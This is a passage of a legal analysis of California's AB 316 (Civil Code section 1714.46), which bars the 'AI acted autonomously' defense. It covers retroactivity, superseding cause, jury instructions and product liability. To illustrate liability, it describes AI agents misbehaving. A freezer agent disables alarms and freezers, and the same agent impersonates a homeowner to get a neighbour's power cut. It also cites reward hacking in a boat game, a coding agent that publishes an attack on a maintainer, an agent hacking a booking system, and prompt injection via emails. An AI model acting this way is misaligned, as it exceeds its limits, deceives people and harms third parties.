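California law presumes that new statutes are not retroactive. Section 3 of the Civil Code says that no part of the code is retroactive "unless expressly so declared". Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988), a law without such a declaration applies retroactively only if other evidence makes it very clear that lawmakers intended it. That case concerned Proposition 51, a ballot measure that limited each defendant's liability for losses such as pain and suffering to its own share of the fault. The court held that applying the measure to an injury that happened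 before it passed would be retroactive, even if the trial came later. By the same reasoning, the filing date would not help the rental firm either.

The firm's best reply is that section 1714.46 regulates trials. In *Tapia v. Superior Court (People)* (1991), a man was awaiting trial for a February 1989 murder when voters approved a measure in June 1990 under which judges, rather than lawyers, would question prospective jurors. The California Supreme Court applied the measure to his trial because it governed jury questioning, which had not happened yet. Section 1714.46 sounds similar because it provides that a defendant "may not assert" a certain defense.

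But the court treated laws that change the legal consequences of past conduct differently. It described an earlier decision that applied a new filing requirement in malpractice suits, partly because the requirement did not take away "any defense on the merits". Section 1714.46 does take away a defense, at least in form.

The California Supreme Court's *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004) is a closer comparison. Rowdy Elsner, a roofer, injured his ankle when a scaffold collapsed in December 1998. A change in the law that took effect in 2000 let injured workers use the state's workplace safety rules as evidence against companies other than their employer. The trial judge let Elsner's jury consider those rules, and it awarded him more than $630,000. The Supreme Court held that the judge was wrong to do so because the change, though it looked like a rule of evidence, made the contractor potentially liable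 for conduct that might have been careful enough in 1998.

The rental firm could still get some help from *Elsner*. The court did not consider it retroactive to use the safety rules to establish a duty that the contractor already owed. Likewise, if California law never recognized the autonomy defense, banning it takes nothing away from the software company. The privacy committee's staff said that the bill would codify the "obvious", and the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff described it as "making clear" where defendants stood. But the courts have the final say on whether a statute only declares existing law, as the *National Law Review* explains. The *Elsner* court also warned against lightly presuming that the Legislature "engaged in an idle act" when it amends a statute.

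Section 1714.45, the neighboring section of the Civil Code, gave tobacco companies immunity from many lawsuits in 1988. It expressly stated that it did not change existing law and that it applied to cases already "pending". AB 316 contains neither statement, though the Legislature could have included them.

A court will therefore probably not apply section 1714.46 against a defendant with a real superseding-cause argument about harm done before 2026. But the separate-actor argument was probably never valid, so a judge could reject it under the older law and keep it from the jury.

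### Systems released before the ban

The question is harder if a developer releases a model in 2025 and it injures someone in 2026. In *Myers v. Philip Morris Cos.* (2002), the plaintiff learned that she had lung cancer in April 1998, three months after the Legislature had repealed the tobacco companies' immunity. The California Supreme Court held that she still could not sue over cigarettes the companies had made and sold while the immunity was in force, because what mattered was when the companies had acted.

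A developer could use *Myers* to argue that the law in force on the release date governs. The comparison is imperfect because the immunity in that case had made selling tobacco lawful for ten years, and companies could rely on it. Developers had no such assurance of an autonomy defense from any statute or American decision. California's attorney general argued in *Myers* that the repeal only removed a defense from future trials. The court rejected that description, so it did not have to decide when a law that only removes a defense would apply.

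Most developers would also have trouble arguing that their conduct ended in 2025. A company that runs a model on its own servers chooses every day to keep offering it. A publisher of open weights could make the argument more easily, since it may have done nothing with the model after posting the files.

### Federal courts and other states

Section 1714.46 has no geographic limit. It applies where California law governs the claim, even if the defendant is based outside California or the case is in a court outside the California system.

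AB 316's rule that autonomy "shall not be a defense" should also apply when a state claim is heard in federal court, as happened in *Myers*. That case began in a state court in Tulare County, but the tobacco companies moved it to federal court, and the federal appeals court asked the California Supreme Court what the state's statute meant. Under *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins*, a 1938 US Supreme Court decision, federal courts apply state law to the substance of state claims but follow their own procedure. A federal judge should therefore apply the rule on autonomy, because it is substantive. The words "may not assert" look more procedural, so federal rules on pleading and evidence might override them. This would make little practical difference, because those rules let a judge strike a legally invalid defense and exclude irrelevant evidence.

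The ban does not apply to claims under federal law, because a state cannot decide what counts as a defense to them. A rejected job applicant might sue under both California's Fair Employment and Housing Act and Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The ban would apply only to the California claim, even if one jury heard both.

Courts in other states use their own rules to choose which state's law applies. Many look for the state with the closest connection to the dispute, which in an injury case is often where the injury happened. If a San Francisco company's AI injures a Nevada resident in Nevada, a Nevada court would probably apply Nevada law rather than section 1714.46. A California court hearing the same case would consider which state's interests would suffer more if its law were not applied. If the parties agreed by contract that California law governs their disputes,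 a court elsewhere would usually respect that choice for a contract claim, but the clause covers a tort claim only if it is broad enough.

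## What a defendant can still argue

A company can still show a jury that its AI acted without instructions and that nobody had ever seen it act that way. It cannot argue that it owes nothing because the AI acted independently. Courts have yet to decide what happens when a company was careless but blames the harm on how strangely its AI then behaved.

The rental firm's lost bookings are a poor test of this, because its negligence claim might fail anyway under the rule on purely economic loss. Suppose instead a developer sells an AI agent that runs the freezers in cold-storage warehouses. A warehouse operator installs it and tells it to cut the electricity bill. In testing, the agent always did this by shifting the cooling to hours when electricity was cheaper. One hot afternoon in the operator's warehouse, it raises the temperature at which the alarm sounds, switches off the freezers and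 ruins a grocer's stock of fish. The grocer sues the developer for negligence.

### The wording of the saving clause

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code still allows a defendant to present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

The first item is badly drafted. Evidence is what a party uses to prove a defense, so it can't be an example of one. Causation and foreseeability are also mostly part of the plaintiff's case.

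A plaintiff could try to exploit the slip by arguing that the clause protects this evidence only when it supports an affirmative defense, not when the defendant is merely denying her claims. That reading would oddly let the developer use its test records to prove a defense on which it has the burden of proof, but not to answer an accusation on which the grocer has the burden. Subdivision (b) also bars only the assertion that the AI autonomously caused the harm. A developer that denies being careless isn't asserting that, so it doesn't need an exception.

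The clause lets a defendant present any *other* affirmative defense, meaning any except the autonomy defense, so a defendant can't use it to revive the autonomy defense under a new name. The clause doesn't settle whether superseding cause is an "other" defense when the superseding event is the AI's own act, because that depends on how much subdivision (b) bars.

Read literally, the words "may not assert" might also stop a developer that did nothing wrong from explaining what happened. Jurors will want to know why the fish spoiled if nobody was careless, and the true answer may be that the agent switched off the freezers on its own. The California State Assembly staff's summary describes a narrower ban, under which a defendant may not assert "as a defense" that the AI acted autonomously. That phrase suggests that the developer can state the fact for some other purpose, and the protection for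 causation evidence supports the same conclusion. If a judge forbade the explanation, a careful company could not give a full account of the loss, and jurors would probably assume it had been careless.

### Whether an AI is a "person or entity"

The clause also lets a defendant blame "any other person or entity". If an AI counted as an entity, the developer could ask jurors to assign 80 percent of the fault to the AI, and the autonomy defense could still reduce the developer's liability.

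Section 1714.46 does not define "entity", a slightly unfortunate word because the *Moffatt* tribunal used "separate legal entity" to describe the argument that the Legislature wanted to ban. But California's jury instructions make it hard to assign an AI a share of responsibility. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability*, jurors divide 100 percent of the responsibility among the persons listed on the verdict form. A "person" can be "an individual or a business entity", and an AI agent is neither.

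Fault also requires a duty, and software has no legal duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that AI agents should have them. Even if a legislature imposed such duties, subdivision (b) would still bar a California defendant from blaming its own AI agent unless lawmakers also changed that subdivision.

This closes off a compromise that some scholars expected. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a *Texas Law Review* article, rejects both some commentators' view that developers should be wholly liable for what their AI does and others' view that superseding cause should protect them. It predicts that an intervening cause will usually reduce a developer's liability through comparative fault. In California, that works if the intervening cause is a person, such as a warehouse manager who tampered with the agent, but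 not if it is only the AI, because then there is no one else to share the fault.

### The narrow reading

On a narrow reading, subdivision (b) bars a defendant only from treating the AI as a responsible actor. The developer could not argue that the agent is to blame instead of the company, but it could still argue that the agent's act was so extraordinary that the law should treat it as a superseding cause, as it might argue about a freak storm.

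Statements made while the bill was pending support this. Staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that AI systems "are not responsible actors" but tools that people use, and that it makes no difference whether a tool functions autonomously. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would stop only a "specious legal argument about that product having its own autonomy".

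The best evidence that a defendant can still argue that a harm was unforeseeable comes from the bill's sponsor, the Children's Advocacy Institute. After the Senate added the saving clause, the institute assured the governor that makers and users of AI would be "equally responsible or not responsible" for harm as makers and users of every other machine. The maker of an ordinary thermostat may argue that nobody could have foreseen how it failed, so equal treatment means the maker of an AI may argue the same.

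Law firms have mostly described the ban in terms that fit the narrow reading. Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted" and tells clients that a plaintiff must still show the harm was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's conduct. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore summarizes it as a rule that the user of AI, but not the technology, may be liable. Neither firm discusses superseding cause, though. And Baker Botts mainly describes the ban as ruling out arguments that an AI's independent decision-making absolves the people behind it, which fits the broad reading just as well.

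### The broad reading

On the broad reading, a defendant also may not call its AI's unexpected act a superseding cause. The wording favors this reading because subdivision (b) is about what "caused" the harm. If lawmakers had been worried only about AI being treated as a legal person, they could have written that an AI isn't one. The argument that software can bear legal responsibility also had almost no chance in court, so banning only that argument would have changed very little, and California courts are reluctant to conclude that the Legislature passed a law with no effect.

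Assembly staff wanted to stop defendants from calling an AI an "independent cause". They also expected the bill to simplify causation in claims ranging from defamation to product liability.

Either side can quote Yao (2026), *Acting with AI*, a Stanford paper on liability for AI agents. Yao describes AB 316 as a move away from "the fiction that autonomous AI action breaks the chain" of human accountability, which is the broad reading. But Yao also writes that the law bars autonomy as a "standalone defense". The word "standalone", which is not in the statute, implies that autonomy could still be part of another defense.

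The main objection to the broad reading is that the final text protects evidence about foreseeability. The Assembly analysis still says that the bill "seeks to foreclose" the contention that an AI acted unforeseeably, but it is hard to see how a law could foreclose that contention while protecting the evidence for it.

The sentence about foreclosing may be left over from before the saving clause was added, and courts follow the enacted text over a staff analysis if the two conflict. But the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses described the saving clause as a clarification. If the clause only clarified the bill, the bill never barred foreseeability evidence, and the sentence must always have meant less than it appears to.

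The two can be reconciled. Foreseeability in a negligence case is about whether a reasonable developer should have anticipated this kind of harm and guarded against it. The staff wanted to foreclose a different argument, that the AI acted unforeseeably and its act was therefore an independent cause. A judge can let the developer use its test records to show that it acted reasonably, and still bar it from arguing that the AI's act was an independent cause. The saving clause does rule out the even broader reading that TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared, under which a court would exclude the records altogether.

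The broad reading is probably the better one, and it limits defendants less than it seems to. In *Akins v. County of Sonoma* (1967), which the Judicial Council of California quotes in its notes on superseding cause, the state's Supreme Court described an intervening cause as a "later cause of independent origin". The developer's own agent, doing the job the developer built it to do, is hardly independent of the developer. The broad reading therefore treats AI much like other machines, since the thermostat maker can argue that it had no reason to expect the failure but can't easily argue that its own thermostat was an outside force.

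A 2018 appeals court decision in the same notes, *Novak v. Continental Tire North America*, lists six factors for deciding whether an intervening force is a superseding cause. Three concern a third person: whether the force came from that person's act, whether the act makes that person liable, and how culpable that person was. None of these helps a defendant who can point only to software as the intervening force. A fourth factor is whether the force operated independently of the situation the defendant's negligence created, which will usually count against the company that deployed the agent. The other two factors might help: whether the harm was different in kind from what one would expect, and whether the event looks extraordinary in hindsight.

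A developer would have a better argument if its AI kept learning after the sale and had changed somewhat by the time it caused the harm. Even then, the developer would have a stronger defense if it blamed the company that supplied the new training data, which the saving clause allows.

### An action nobody saw in testing

Suppose the freezer developer simulated 40,000 days of warehouse operation before it released the agent, and the agent never switched off the freezers. The developer can show the jury these results under either reading of the statute, because they are evidence that it took reasonable care. If it also gave the agent sensible limits and the jury finds that a reasonable developer would have done no more, the developer wins because the grocer has failed to prove negligence, and the ban does not change that outcome.

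The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If an event never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For 40,000 simulated days, that is 0.0075 percent a day. At that rate, 2,000 warehouses using the agent all year (730,000 warehouse-days) would have about 55 shutdowns. This also assumes that the simulation resembled real warehouses. With a statistician's help, a grocer's lawyer could use the developer's best exhibit to argue that the developer should have fitted a backup.

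The developer may still answer that nobody could have predicted this particular shutdown. Yao argues that developers can't predict which error a model will make in response to a new input, nor can users predict which steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. If neither can foresee how the harm will happen, Yao argues, proximate cause becomes a legal fiction that courts apply after the fact.

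California law requires only that the general character of the harm be foreseeable. In *Lawson v. Safeway Inc.* (2010), an appeals court emphasized the foreseeability of the risk of harm, "not of the particular intervening act". Yao reports a similar proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior, under which alignment failures (where an AI pursues something its makers did not intend) are foreseeable as a class even if no single failure is. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care but doubts that it helps divide fault among several companies.

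Whether a harm was foreseeable can depend on how specifically it is described, as one of Yao's examples shows. In February 2026 a volunteer software maintainer rejected a contribution from an AI coding agent, and the agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on the volunteer. The agent's operator had let it blog and had not read the post. The operator may well never have imagined an AI attacking someone over rejected code, but damage to somebody's reputation is an obvious risk of letting software publish whatever it writes.

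Switching off the freezers to cut the electricity bill is a familiar kind of AI mistake. The privacy committee's staff told legislators about a similar one by an AI that Dario Amodei, now the head of the AI company Anthropic, once trained to play a boat-racing video game. It scored more points by driving in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire than it could by finishing the race. The grocer could use such well-known examples to argue that a reasonable developer expects an AI to find a perverse way to meet its target, even if the developer can't guess which way.

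It also would not help the developer to show that no ordinary warehouse manager would have done what the agent did. In *Campodonico v. State Auto Parks, Inc.* (1970), an appeals court noted that "extraordinary" could mean either unforeseeable or outside what an ordinary person would do, and held that only the first meaning is correct in an instruction on superseding cause. The case involved crime, which property owners can foresee even though ordinary people rarely commit it. An AI's behavior can likewise be predictable for an AI even if it would be bizarre for a person.

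Scholars disagree about how much weight to give unpredictability. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, writes that many scholars doubt that developers and deployers should be liable in tort. Herbosch attributes this doubt to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive, and points out that human decisions are also imperfect. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, praise a Stanford white paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay for explaining why autonomy should not by itself create a gap in responsibility.

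Jurors may be less receptive than scholars to the argument that an AI's conduct was unforeseeable. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, the trial consultant Jorge Monroy warns that jurors may treat unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence that the company's safeguards were inadequate. A developer that repeatedly tells the jury it was surprised may therefore strengthen the case against it.

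### A case that depends on the reading

If the developer was careless, for instance by letting the agent change alarm settings for no good reason, it will lose on either reading. For the defense to succeed under *Akins*, the developer would have to show that neither the intervening event nor the type of injury was foreseeable, and spoiled food is a foreseeable result of an unreliable freezer alarm.

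The two readings give different results only in an unusual case. Suppose the developer carelessly let the agent send email from the warehouse's account, although it only needed to read price notices. The agent works out that electricity is cheaper when local demand is low. It emails the utility, posing as the owner of the house next door, and asks the utility to cut off the house's power. The neighbor's basement pump stops, the basement floods, and the neighbor sues.

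The developer might admit that it was careless but argue that the obvious risks of an open email account are leaked information and false orders, and that nobody would think of a flooded basement. It could present this as a superseding cause on the narrow reading, and might win, but the broad reading would bar the argument.

The developer would then argue, without mentioning autonomy, that the flood was not among the risks that made its conduct careless. A court would have to decide whether this is permitted evidence about foreseeability or the barred defense in different words. In *Ewart v. Southern California Gas Co.* (1965), a California appeals court observed that a finding of superseding cause is a finding that the harm was outside the risk the defendant created, so the developer's argument is nearly the same as arguing superseding cause.

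The jury instructions complicate this point in practice. The Judicial Council of California's substantial-factor instruction does not mention foreseeability. Jurors considering causation normally hear about unforeseeable events through the superseding-cause instruction. If the judge withholds that instruction, foreseeability will mainly affect whether jurors think the developer was careless, which the developer has already admitted.

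### Ten defense statements

The same fact can be permissible or not depending on what the defendant concludes from it. These are statements that the freezer developer might make:

| Statement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI decided alone, so we are not liable." | Barred | This is the autonomy defense. |
| "The AI was 80 percent at fault." | Barred | An AI is not a person or entity that can bear fault. |
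| "We took every reasonable precaution, and the agent did it anyway." | Disputed, probably allowed | The developer is denying carelessness and explaining the loss. It does not claim that autonomy excuses it. |
| "No one could have predicted this, so we had no reason to guard against it." | Allowed | Foreseeability helps to determine whether the developer was careless. |
| "We made a mistake, but no one could have predicted what the agent would do." | Disputed | This is superseding cause, which is open on the narrow reading and barred on the broad one. |
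| "We tested to the industry standard." | Allowed | This is evidence of reasonable care, although jurors may decide that the whole industry tests too little. |
| "The user disabled the safeguards." | Allowed | The saving clause protects evidence of somebody else's fault. |
| "A hacker took control of the agent." | Allowed | The alleged cause is a person's crime. |
| "We told the agent never to touch the alarm." | Allowed as evidence of care | The instruction was a precaution, but the agent's disobedience is no excuse. |
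| "No one can explain why the agent did this, so the grocer has not proved her case." | Probably allowed | The grocer still has the burden of proof. |

The last statement will often be weak. If the grocer claims that the developer set no minimum level of cooling, she has to show that a reasonable developer would have set one and that doing so would probably have saved the fish. She doesn't have to explain what happened inside the model. If she claims instead that the developer trained the model badly, she may need an explanation of the model's workings that nobody can give.

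A developer can still blame a hacker, but that defense may fail. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) covers intentional and criminal acts by third parties, and the developer would have to prove that the crime came after its own conduct and that it could not reasonably have foreseen the crime. Many attacks on AI agents work by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Developers know about this technique, so they will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. Section 1714.46 does not affect the question of foreseeability as long as the developer blames the hacker and not the agent's autonomy.

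### Enforcing the ban before trial

Section 1714.46 contains no procedure for enforcing the ban, so plaintiffs will have to use the ordinary ones. They can first object when the defendant files its answer, which responds to the complaint and lists any affirmative defenses. If the developer openly pleads that the agent acted autonomously, the grocer has ten days to file a demurrer, which asks the judge to reject a defense as legally insufficient even if its facts are true. She can also ask the judge to strike the passage as improper.

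California defendants often list a dozen or more affirmative defenses in a sentence or two each, and one is usually "superseding cause", without saying what the cause was. The grocer can find out by sending the state's standard written questions, one of which requires the defendant to give the facts behind each defense. If the only facts are about what the agent did, she can ask the judge for summary adjudication, a ruling before trial that the defense has no merit. That motion would probably produce the first real decision on the two readings, because it separates the legal question from the rest of the case.

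Just before trial, either side can file a motion *in limine*, which asks the judge to exclude evidence or forbid an argument. A good motion for the grocer would ask the judge to forbid the developer to argue that it isn't liable because the agent acted independently. A broader order excluding all evidence that the agent acted on its own would conflict with the saving clause and give the developer a good ground for appeal. The grocer may also want that evidence herself, since a company that left software to run freezers with nobody watching sounds careless. The ban restricts only defendants, so she can emphasize the agent's autonomy.

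### Objections and jury instructions

Judges will find it hard to separate permitted arguments from the barred defense during trial. For example, the developer's lawyer might tell the jury in closing that no human switched off those freezers. That is true and relevant, but jurors may draw the barred conclusion from it themselves. The grocer's lawyer can object, but a judge will probably allow the statement unless the developer's lawyer adds that the developer is therefore not responsible.

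The judge can address this by telling jurors what they may use the evidence for. California's standard instruction on evidence admitted for a limited purpose is No. 206 in the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions (CACI 18–01)*. Here, the judge might tell jurors to consider the agent's independent behavior when they decide whether the developer was careful, but not to treat it as an excuse in itself.

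No standard jury instruction deals with section 1714.46. The Judicial Council of California did not include one in its July 2026 supplement or in the proposals in its *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026). Those proposals would take effect on 11 December 2026 and would leave the superseding-cause instruction, No. 432, unchanged.

Instruction No. 432 does not suit an AI. It has a blank for the name of the third party whose "later misconduct" the defendant blames, and the developer would have to fill it with the name of its own product. Jurors would then have to decide whether the developer had reason to expect the product to act in a "negligent" or "wrongful" manner, although software can't be negligent. A judge who adopts the narrow reading would have to rewrite the instruction to refer to an event, while one who adopts the broad reading would refuse to give it. Under the Judicial Council's notes,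 judges similarly should not give the instruction when the law already makes the defendant liable for later negligence, as it does when a doctor makes an accident victim's injuries worse.

The lawyers can write their own instruction instead. The Judicial Council's set is official but not mandatory, according to the Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Jury Instructions*, and each side may propose its own wording. The grocer's lawyer might suggest this:

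> The fact that the AI agent acted on its own does not excuse the developer from responsibility. You may consider how the agent behaved, and whether the developer should have expected that behavior, in deciding whether the developer used reasonable care.

The developer's lawyer would ask the judge to add that jurors may also consider the agent's behavior when deciding what caused the harm. The saving clause strongly supports that request. The grocer would probably accept the addition if the judge also read the standard instruction on multiple causes, which says that a careless defendant stays responsible even if some other event contributed.

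If the judge wrongly refuses an instruction, the losing side can appeal, but the California Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994) that no error in civil jury instructions leads to automatic reversal. A grocer who lost after the judge let the jury consider the autonomy defense would have to show that this error probably affected the verdict. That would be difficult if the jury had also found that the developer was careful, because then she would have lost anyway.

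## How the ban works in different kinds of claim

The ban matters most in negligence claims, such as the one brought by the grocer who lost her fish. A plaintiff injured by a defective product could usually have beaten the autonomy defense without a statute. A plaintiff who alleges fraud or deliberate discrimination must prove that some human being had a guilty state of mind, and AB 316 does not help her do that.

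### Negligence

The Legislature gave one worked example, in which poorly tested software from an invented company, XYZ Corp., makes a self-driving car hit a pedestrian at a road closure. XYZ had advertised the software as highly reliable and extensively tested. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments AB 316* (2025) goes through the claim one element at a time.

| Element | What the pedestrian argues | Autonomy argument before 2026 | Under section 1714.46 |
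|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | XYZ sells software that steers cars, so it owes the public reasonable care. | None | No change |
| Breach | A reasonable company would have tested for road closures. | None, though XYZ could deny that it was careless | No change |
| Causation in fact | Proper testing would have prevented the crash. | "The AI's misreading caused the crash, not our testing." This was weak, since a harm can have several causes. | Barred as an excuse, but XYZ can still argue that testing would have made no difference |
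| Proximate cause | Closures are common, so a crash at one was foreseeable. | "The AI's acceleration was an independent cause." | Barred on the broad reading, open but weak on the narrow one |
| Damages | She has medical bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering. | None | No change |

The ban therefore mainly affects proximate cause. Assembly staff expected XYZ to also blame the car's manufacturer for leaving out a manual override. They wrote that this could reduce the pedestrian's award but not eliminate it, unless a court accepted the defense that the AI's autonomy was an independent cause.

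The staff dealt with causation in fact too quickly. They reasoned that the crash would not have happened without XYZ's defective software, but the pedestrian has to connect the crash to XYZ's carelessness in skipping the recommended tests. If the closure was so unusual that those tests would not have included anything like it, running them would not have prevented the crash. The saving clause lets XYZ offer evidence of this.

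A crash in California shows where a plaintiff would look for fault in such a claim. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise pulled over after a collision and dragged a pedestrian trapped beneath it. The car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision and ran its default routine for pulling over. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use the crash to argue that traditional negligence analysis is poorly equipped for AI, because the developer can say it made a general-purpose tool and the user can say he gave a lawful instruction. But negligence analysis seems able to handle this case. Investigators traced the injury to a routine that people had written without adequately providing for a person under the car, and a jury can decide whether careful engineers would have done better.

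A plaintiff does not always need to know what happened inside the model. In the Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat Lior says courts "need not always pierce the black box". She says a court could infer fault just from the fact that a self-driving car ran a red light. A developer may answer that the path from its design to the harm was too novel or obscure to foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that this reasoning misplaces responsibility, and California's rule that only the general character of the harm must be foreseeable leads to much the same result.

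### Product liability

California developed strict product liability because mass production had made carelessness hard to prove. A buyer injured by a factory-made product rarely knew who in a long chain of production had made the mistake, and usually had no contract with the manufacturer. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers could anticipate hazards and insure against them, while an injured buyer might be ruined. *The platform is the product*, an essay on SCOCAblog, a blog about that court, traces the rule to his opinions and explains the tests courts use now.

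A product can be defective because a particular unit came out wrong, because the whole design is unsafe, or because the maker gave inadequate warnings. AI cases mostly concern design and warnings. A plaintiff can prove a design defect in either of two ways:

- **Consumer expectations:** the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
- **Risk-benefit:** the design's risks outweighed its benefits, considering whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. In California the plaintiff has to show only that the design caused her injury, and the maker must then prove that the benefits were greater.

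The pedestrian could use either test against XYZ. People expect a self-driving car to stop at a closed road, and XYZ could have designed the software to slow down whenever its data were unclear. Saying that the AI accelerated on its own would not help XYZ, because a maker who tells jurors that its product did something dangerous with nobody directing it comes close to describing the defect. The ban therefore does very little to weaken XYZ's defense.

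Failure to warn is different, because the plaintiff must show that the maker knew of the risk or could have known of it from the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer can therefore argue that nobody yet knew a model could behave this way, and the saving clause lets it present evidence for this. This argument is stronger for a new kind of failure than for a familiar one, such as a chatbot that makes things up.

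### Whether software is a product

None of this helps a plaintiff if the court decides that the AI is a service, since strict product liability covers only products. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines a product as tangible personal property, but the definition can also include intangible things that companies distribute and people use in a similar way. XYZ's software is easy to classify as a product because it is part of a car, but a chatbot or an AI agent that runs on the developer's servers is much harder to classify.

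The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had allegedly become attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that its app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 the judge let the product claims go ahead so far as they arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way to report problems. The judge also let Garcia pursue a failure-to-warn claim, based on her allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers.

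The ruling also applied to Google. Garcia alleged that the underlying model originated at Google and that Google helped build it into the app. The judge accepted these allegations as enough to treat Google as the maker of a component. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worries that this reasoning could make anyone who supplies a model for someone else's product strictly liable for what the product does.

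Goldman, a law professor, thinks intangible things should never count as products. He calls the judge's distinction between the app and its expressions illusory, because nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what the app does. That objection is strong when the alleged harm comes from a chatbot's words, but much weaker when an AI agent switches off a warehouse's freezers, because the agent is not expressing anything. Mukherjee and Chang, however, suggest that *Garcia* may have little application to purely functional agents, which lack the humanlike design at issue in that case.

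The defendants in *Garcia* argued that users have a free-speech right to receive what the chatbot writes. Nobody in the case relied on the autonomy defense. The judge remarked in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights, though Goldman complains that no one had said it was.

*Garcia* has limited weight in California. The ruling applied Florida law at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the judge later declined to send the product question to an appeals court. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with suits by other families (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*), so the case will probably never produce a final ruling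 on the product question.

California's trial courts disagree about whether online platforms and apps are products. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a case about addictive social media, the judge threw out the product liability claims because a platform is not tangible. The judge in *Neville v. Snap*, which concerned minors who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims continue. Two California courts have treated the Uber app as part of a transportation service, while a federal court applying California law called it a product. SCOCAblog's essay proposes that the law treat all such software as a product, partly because it works the same way for every user.

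Whether ChatGPT is a product is now a question before the San Francisco court coordinating twelve suits against its maker, OpenAI. The plaintiffs claim both strict product liability and negligence, the National Law Review reports. In *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, defense lawyers McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) take the proceeding's official title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", as a sign that courts are willing to embrace the product liability theory. That reads too much into a title, because an order assigning cases to one judge does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In three Florida lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting, OpenAI denies that it is, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

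A plaintiff whose product claims fail can still win on negligence. In *K.G.M.*, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 after the judge had dismissed the product claims. But the plaintiff must then prove that the defendant was careless, which gives the defendant a reason to bring up how unpredictable its AI was.

### Claims that need a guilty state of mind

Some claims require proof of more than carelessness. Staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee asked how lawsuits for defamation, fraud or discrimination would work when an AI is the source of the harm, and the bill leaves that question open. Section 1714.46 stops defendants from blaming an autonomous AI, but when a claim depends on what a human knew or wanted, the plaintiff still needs evidence of it.

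Fraud in California requires a false statement that the defendant knew was false or made recklessly, intending to induce someone to act. Suppose the software company's AI sales agent invents a security certificate, and the rental firm signs a contract because of it. The company cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent invented the certificate by itself. It can argue that nobody at the company knew the statement was false, which denies an element of fraud that the rental firm must prove. The firm would do better to claim negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did against Air Canada. Its fraud claim is stronger if earlier customers had complained about the certificate and the company left the agent running, because somebody at the company then knew about the problem.

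The privacy committee's staff listed defamation as an intentional tort, while the Assembly's final analysis listed it with negligence. Which category fits depends largely on the plaintiff. A private person can often win by proving carelessness, but a public figure must prove "actual malice", that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In July 2026, Google failed to get a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). If a court treats Starbuck as a public figure, he will need evidence about people at Google, since a model has no beliefs about whether its output is true.

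In discrimination law, a rejected applicant can sometimes sue over an employer's selection method because it excludes one group far more often than others, even if no one intended that. The AI's autonomy was never a good defense to that claim, because the employer chose the method. An applicant who instead alleges deliberate discrimination has to show intent in a human decision. The privacy committee's staff noted that plaintiffs in existing cases had done this by pointing to the people who designed a tool to make discriminatory classifications. Intent is harder to prove against an employer who bought a tool without knowing that it had learned to penalize women.

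Computer intrusion raises the same difficulty, and AI agents have made it a practical problem. Axios describes a man in Australia who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. The main federal computer-crime statute applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization, and Mukherjee and Chang point out that an AI cannot meet that requirement. The man seems to have intended only to get into the class. Under a California law that required knowing access, the ban would stop him from blaming the agent, but the gym would still have to prove that he knew what the agent was going to do.

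### Three proposals for the missing intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that the law presume an AI intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, instead of looking for actual intent. Where a claim against a human would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI acted reasonably. For defamation, they would compare a language model to a badly designed product instead of a careless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training data carefully, test and update the model, and filter its output.

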